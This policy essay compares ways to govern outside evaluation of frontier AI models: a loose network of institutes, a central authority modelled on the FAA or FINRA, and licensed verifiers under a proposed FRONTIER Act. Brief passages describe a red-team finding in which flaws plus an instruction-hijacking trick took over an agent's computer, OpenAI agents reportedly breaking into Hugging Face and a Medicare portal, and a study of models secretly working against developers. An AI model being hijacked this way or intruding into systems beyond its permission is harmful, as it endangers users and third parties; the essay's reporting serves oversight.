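One reason to prefer cooperation without a binding charter is that governments treat powerful AI models as a matter of national security and are unlikely to let an outside body decide who may examine them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a milder line in November 2026. She favoured more exchanges between countries on risk assessment but stressed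 that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Supporters also think the science of evaluation is too young for fixed standards. A charter written in 2023 might well have prescribed tests made up of written questions with known answers. Evaluators now also have to test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. A federation would have needed a vote to change its standard, while a network can publish new advice without one.

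Loose agreements are also quick to make. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) describes a memorandum that ministers from the two countries signed in Canberra in May 2026. Under it, their AI institutes share research findings, work together on test methods and may exchange staff. Memoranda of this kind are rarely legally binding, so the two governments did not have to settle who would enforce this one.

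### The network of government institutes

The largest example of this kind of cooperation is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments announced it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and established it that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

The Future Society, a think tank, set out the hopes for the network in *Safer together* (2024). Institutes could warn one another of incidents, and each could specialise in what it did best. They might also accept one another's test results, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in several countries. The Future Society wanted a secretariat to organise this work. The secretariat could rotate among the members, stay in one country or sit inside a body such as the OECD. A rotating secretariat would spread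 influence but lose experience at every handover, while a permanent host might put its own priorities first.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement and mentions no power over the other members.

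The network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. The document advises outside evaluators on tests that software grades, often with the help of another AI model. Evaluators should define what a test is meant to measure before running it, avoid tests on which the leading models all score too highly to tell apart, and compare the software's grades with human judgements on a sample of answers. Every model must be scored the same way, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

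This advice is useful but narrow. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, or how to interpret results. It also leaves out studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, which is what Alder and Birch disagreed about in the example above. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will turn to agents next. Individual members also publish their own views on unsettled questions. France's institute, for example, advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

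The document gives some support to the argument that the science is still young, since ten governments had good reason to start with the simplest tests. But it weakens the argument that cooperation is faster without a binding charter. Although the network formed quickly, it then took more than a year and a half to agree on non-binding advice. It has no evident means of making a developer hand over a model or a member share a finding, and it cannot settle disagreements between institutes about a model.

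Voluntary work between one institute and one company has produced more tangible results. In July 2025 OpenAI let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, though no charter required it to. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's staff found two new security flaws, which they at first thought were harmless because of the product's other defences. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

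### The American block on Britain's access

Britain found out how much its own testing depended on another member of the network when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) notes that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

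On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but ministers never publicly acknowledged a general loss of access.

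The block lasted about three weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited talks with the US government and the companies, some of which took place at a gathering hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026).

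AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, and Britain coordinates the network both countries belong to. This did not protect AISI's access to models, which depends on voluntary agreements with developers that answer to another government. Even a short delay matters, because an institute that receives a model after release can no longer help decide whether the release is safe.

It is less clear that a charter would have helped. Under the model charter's common access terms, Anthropic and OpenAI would have owed AISI the same access as any other member. The companies could have cited that contract when the White House made its request, but not against a legal ban, and the United States had already imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June. So a contract between evaluators and developers might withstand informal government pressure, but only governments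 could agree to limit their own power to ban access.

### What the developers share

The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, is equally loose. Its report on outside assessment describes what member firms do or have considered, but does not prescribe standards. According to the report, assessors can check a developer's work by rerunning the most worrying tests, particularly where a model scored just below a danger threshold. To do this, they need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

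The report lets the developer decide when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. It also concedes that, without technical standards, assessors structure their work differently, which makes their results hard to compare. This weakens the case for delaying standards until the science improves, because scientists can hardly learn which methods work best if they cannot compare results.

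METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what several companies will accept voluntarily. Each participant let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one, but it could disclose non-public information about a company only with that company's approval.

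### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The promises followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's team was working inside Anthropic by 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

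At Anthropic, six METR staff can see roughly what the company's own risk teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. For similar reasons, the six cannot share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. So even the industry's most generous arrangement restricts the exchange of findings that loose cooperation depends on.

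OpenAI gave each assessor a separate task. Apollo has six people and four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire monitors training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

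The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

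The table sets these terms beside the model charter's.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Model charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses | Lottery among qualified members |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Material for an agreed task; no access to internal Slack messages | Same terms for every member |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the restricted categories | Apollo: approved staff only, unless OpenAI is involved | Contract lists in advance who may talk and what they may share |
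| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Apollo: confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Panel removes dangerous details but cannot alter conclusions |
| Delay | None announced | OpenAI may request one | Up to ten working days for a security check |
| Publication | No company veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | No approval needed |

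Under a common charter, individual contracts would no longer need to set most of these terms. Some details would still have to vary, because an assessor studying a training run needs different data from one reviewing finished tests. The model charter's security panel covers dangerous information but not trade secrets, which worry companies at least as much. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), fear of losing trade secrets led both Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what evaluators could publish. The common access contract would have to include a single definition of a trade secret for all members.

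METR's two arrangements show how much access depends on the developer. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it has one training run to examine, with a second assessment still under discussion. OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment is narrower than METR proposed. The difference between the two companies can hardly be due to METR's competence. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalls watching outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

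OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help develop good practice. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Supporters of loose cooperation can add that both companies let evaluators in within about nine weeks of promising to, far sooner than anyone could have negotiated a charter. Critics could also compare OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic had published. Such comparisons put some pressure on the company with less generous terms, but OpenAI can respond by promising to improve later.

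### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, a week before OpenAI named its assessors, governments and companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the Canadian prime minister's list of signatories:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
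- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go badly wrong. Tests should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties.

BetaKit points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan are not on the Canadian list either, although both prime ministers took part in the discussions. Of the ten members of the institutes' network, only Canada and France are on the list. But Google and Meta had signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations in September. Where pledges are voluntary and overlap, a company can choose the one that suits it and still describe itself as committed to outside testing.

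Britain hopes to bring more countries together during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (10 Downing Street, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

### When the ties come under strain

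Critics object that loose ties fail when they are most needed. Institutes readily share advice on how to score a test, but a government has the strongest reasons to withhold a model that is unusually good at hacking. The Future Society warned of part of this problem in 2024, saying that institutes that specialised and relied on one another could suffer badly if a political change ended their cooperation. If the other nine members had left hacking tests to Britain, the American block would have hurt all of them.

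Supporters of voluntary cooperation reply that a binding charter would achieve even less if nobody joined it. The United States and China stayed out of a Paris declaration that had no penalties, so they would be very unlikely to sign a charter that let a central office demand access to their companies' models. Britain got its access back in a few weeks by talking to Washington, and a formal complaint under a charter might well have taken longer.

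The reply is convincing for governments but much less so for private evaluators, which have no sovereignty to protect. METR, Apollo and Transluce could agree on a few minimum terms and refuse any contract that fell short of them. In October METR publicly proposed such terms, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. A month later it accepted a narrower assessment at OpenAI than it had wanted. Had METR refused on its own, it would have lost its insight into OpenAI's largest training run, and OpenAI could have offered the work to a less demanding evaluator. A shared minimum would make refusal less risky, but only if most of the evaluators that OpenAI would consider had agreed to it.

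## The case for one central authority

Supporters of a central authority want a single body to set the standards for testing advanced models, judge whether each model meets them, and be accountable for the result. A developer cannot choose a less demanding evaluator if there is only one. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in the summer of 2026. All three leaders wanted one body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed about how much power the US government should hold.

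Evaluators all recruit from the same small pool of experts, which is part of the argument for a central authority. One body with a large budget could put a virologist and a security researcher on the same model, and keep both long enough to apply what they learn from one model to the next.

Security is another argument for a central authority. Evaluators often need a version of a model without its safeguards, and each organisation with such access gives thieves another way in. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would legally require evaluators to match their security to the sensitivity of what they can access. A small non-profit would struggle to protect that access from a foreign intelligence service. A central authority could run its tests at a few well-guarded sites, although this would bring back the risk of a single break-in that the model charter tries to avoid.

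Supporters also want to know who is responsible if a dangerous model reaches the public. A committee of British MPs considered this question in 2026 after hearing that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits and could pause risky training or prohibit a release.

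In the imagined dispute between Alder and Birch, the central office had to rely on the developer's promise about the release. A central authority could have run Cedar's larger trial itself and blocked the model. But if it had used Birch's two-hour sessions from the start, no separate group like Alder would have existed to contradict it.

### A government agency

The best-known proposal for a government agency is Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. It compares frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A model that failed to meet high safety standards could not go on sale, and the government could reverse a release.

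The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator the unredacted version. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement about how large the risk is.

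The agency could step in on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent overreach, the agency might have to go to court for these remedies and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk.

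With those limits, the agency would be much less central than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. The framework is more tentative, offering several ways to block or deter a release and saying that lawmakers could begin with a lighter one. It also allows government-licensed private evaluators to do the testing. If they did, and the agency could not substitute its own view of the risk, their findings would largely determine what the agency could do. Anthropic recognises that developers might then go "evaluator shopping", and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases, similar to the model charter's lottery.

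Some investors dislike even this much regulation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) notes that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down.

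Australia plans its own regulator. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises what ministers announced on 10 November. Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation and keep up with new rules. The regulator could impose "significant penalties". The announcement included no draft bill or start date, and ministers have yet to define a frontier company.

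Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people able to do this work. A parliamentary committee has since partly answered this question. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants evaluators with employee-like access, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of institutes. The leading developers train abroad, so Australia's central regulator would depend for much of its knowledge on the same loose network that could not protect Britain's access to American models.

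The American testing centre shows how quickly a government can weaken its own agency. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention. A statute could protect an agency's budget and give its director a fixed term, but none of the other American evaluators had to stop publishing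 when this one did.

In an October 2026 letter, scientists asked for one international body instead. Such a body is attractive because a national agency can keep a model off its own market but cannot stop a company from training it elsewhere. Governments have shown some interest, with 21 countries and the European Union calling for international oversight of frontier AI in September. But states would have to create the body by treaty, and they can usually leave treaties. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later. In practice, an international authority would be a federation of governments at best, and without the United States and China it would not oversee most of the important models.

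### A single industry body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Companies would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete with them for talented staff and pay for large amounts of computing. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help it test for threats to national security.

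The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not outsiders could download it. Smaller efforts by start-ups and universities would be exempt. This differs from Anthropic's test, which starts from computing power and money. Benchmarks measure a model's abilities more directly, but they also give developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. Hassabis expects frontier status to carry prestige, which might reduce that temptation.

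At first, developers would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards, and would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would design the tests with the developers at first, and later write secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

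"Up to 30 days" sets only a maximum. A full 30 days would cover the 20 business days (28 calendar days) in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, but a developer that allowed only four days would also be within the limit. Hassabis does not specify who would appoint the board, who would decide that the process had proved itself, or whether the public would see the results, though these choices would largely determine how independent the body was.

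Hassabis told Axios that the body could be running within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it.

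OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce them.

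As of early December 2026, the Standards Authority still appears to be a plan. An October web page describes it as already launched, but that page is unreliable, and no announcement from the companies seems to support that claim.

### What FINRA has and the AI body lacks

Both Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. As Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes. Members' fees pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

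FINRA's powers come from the Maloney Act of 1938, in which Congress let brokers form associations to regulate themselves, provided that the associations registered with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Joining was voluntary, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so a firm that stayed out lost business. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983. By then many large firms answered to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, with two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. In 2007 the NASD took over the exchange's regulation of member firms, and the combined body became FINRA.

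The SEC has specific powers over FINRA beyond general supervision. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. The SEC can also add or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, overturn its penalties and remove its officers for cause.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as of the September reports |
|---|---|---|---|
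| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Not specified | None |
| Public overseer | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Outside approval of rules | SEC | Not specified | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | No legal duty to join |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which usually ends a firm's business | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not set out |
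| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not set out |

The planned Standards Authority therefore resembles FINRA mainly in being an industry body that writes standards. It would have no public overseer like the SEC, and the history of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, suggests that this matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The NASD ran Nasdaq and should have caught this. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers and had let them influence its regulation too much. It made the NASD give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry and spend $100 million on better enforcement. Public oversight did not prevent the capture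 of the NASD, and academics spotted the pattern before the SEC acted. But the SEC could force the NASD to reform, and nobody outside the three AI companies would have that power over the Standards Authority.

Oversight also makes compulsion easier to defend in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business without that review. Hassabis's compulsory stage, in which a failed test would keep a model off the American market, would face the same problem unless a government agency made the final decision.

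FINRA is also much larger, with roughly 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much damage to itself. A body with three founding companies would lose a third of its backers if one left, so its staff would be wary of provoking any of them.

### Incumbents and antitrust law

Critics of an industry body expect the largest companies to write rules that suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found signs of this in the plan OpenAI published in June. OpenAI had worked out in detail how federal law would override state laws but said far less about how to measure danger or who would assess it.

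The critics can find good examples in older standards bodies. In the 1970s, an executive at a manufacturer of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The executive helped draft a question to the society about a rival's product, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply that made the product look unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982.

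Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier, put open-source representatives on the board, and open frontier status to anyone whose model qualifies. These measures would help a small company until its model reached the frontier, when it would face tests that its established rivals had helped design. An independent majority on the board and public comment on draft rules would protect it better, and the SEC arranged both for brokers.

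Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared test protocol is unlikely to violate it, since competitors often agree on technical standards. A joint decision to delay releases or slow development is far riskier, because it looks like an agreement to supply less. A safety motive may not excuse it. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

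Supporters can reply that companies may ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. That would give them some reassurance, but a customer or rival could still sue. Government oversight offers stronger protection, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas dealer sue after the exchange cut off his telephone lines to its members without explanation, a decision the SEC had no power to review. In 1975 the Court ruled that brokers' fixed commissions, which would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing, were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise them. By going ahead without the government, the three companies have given up government oversight, the feature of FINRA that would best protect a coordinated slowdown from a lawsuit. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*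 suggests a remedy, which is for governments to accept the companies' offer and give it legal force.

### The FAA and Boeing

The FAA, the agency in Amodei's analogy, leaves most of the checking of an aircraft's design to the manufacturer, whose employees it authorises to approve drawings, tests and analyses on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016, a few months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

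New software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

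The central agency that Amodei cites depends on a semi-autonomous group inside Boeing, a company it regulates. That group had its own managers and used its own judgement, much like a member body in a federation, but Boeing paid its wages. An AI agency would be under even more pressure to delegate, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. METR's six staff at Anthropic are in some ways better placed than Boeing's group was, because Anthropic does not pay them.

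American airlines went almost 16 years under the FAA, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, so these problems don't make the agency a failure. After the 737 MAX disasters, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and took back the job of certifying each new one as fit to fly, and Congress gave it tighter control over delegation. An industry body without legal powers could have done little more than publish criticism.

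But the FAA was slow to use its powers. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft might suffer 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, and the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's original approval, as a system with one central authority would have required. This time, European officials carried out their own review before letting the aircraft return in January 2021.

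## The case for competing verifiers licensed by government

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed a market in regulation. The government would decide what outcome it wants, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients. If a regulator's results fell short, the government could withdraw its licence. Hadfield and Clark hoped the market would draw money and talent into regulation, which governments had struggled to do alone.

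For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles. One private regulator might inspect carmakers' software and another might monitor cars on the road. Either could lose its licence if its clients' cars exceeded the limit. This differs from self-regulation because the government sets the limit and the carmakers have to meet it.

In the later *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark concede that the approach will not work in all circumstances. Catastrophic AI risk may be one of the harder cases because AI catastrophes, unlike road accidents, have not so far happened often enough to be counted.

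Like the members of a federation, licensed verifiers have their own staff, boards and methods but work to one standard. However, they have no obligations to one another. Under the model charter, every other member receives Alder's worrying result, and Cedar retests the model. A licensed verifier that invents a better test, by contrast, has a commercial reason to keep it from its rivals.

The state also holds the charter. It can change the licence terms without asking the verifiers, which makes the system decentralised in Elazar's sense. A hostile administration could therefore weaken every verifier at once. However, licensing solves the problem of easy exit, because a verifier that gives up its licence loses the work the law reserves for licence holders.

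### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a version of this idea in the US House on 23 July 2026. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), calls the private bodies "independent verification organisations". It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. The bill sorts these companies into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

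| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | Spending on AI development over the same period | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
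| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

The ongoing assessment goes further, since the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a model meets that test. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance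 of disaster at one in 1,000 expects a loss of $1 billion and passes the model, while one that puts it at one in ten expects a loss of $100 billion and fails it. Neither has a record of past disasters to check its estimate against, so the government has set a much less definite outcome than a limit on car accidents.

The licensing system would work like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has 180 days to write rules on licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an assessment.
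2. An applicant submits a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers fix faults, and how it would keep up with new technology.
3. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision.
4. Each very large developer chooses a licensed verifier. It has a year to do so after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. It must then give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
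5. The verifier reports at least every six months, sending its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are enough. The developer must publish a redacted version of the verifier's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Under the bill, a developer does not need a verifier's approval to release a model. If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days and, after a fuller finding, for 90 days at a time. A developer that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day. For lesser faults, the bill fines developers that withhold access or fail to respond, but lets the Under Secretary decide when a developer must follow a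 verifier's advice.

### Conflicts of interest and revocation

The Under Secretary's rules must make verifiers report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. A verifier's lead official must also certify in each report that it has no conflict of interest. The bill itself sets no limit on shareholdings and no waiting period for people who move between a developer and a verifier. But it requires independence from the AI industry as a whole, not just from one client. Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested, might struggle to get a licence even if it assessed only OpenAI.

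The rules must require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified fall short of the standard for catastrophic risk.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
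- It has failed to carry out its other duties under the bill.

The finding about substandard models comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea because it holds verifiers accountable for results. A verifier can keep its licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make, so it has good reason to report faults in writing.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study the market for verifiers every year. It would count the verifiers, check whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and judge how independent they were. The first study would be due a year after the bill became law. That is only about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so there might be little market to study.

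### Progress in Congress and the law in Illinois

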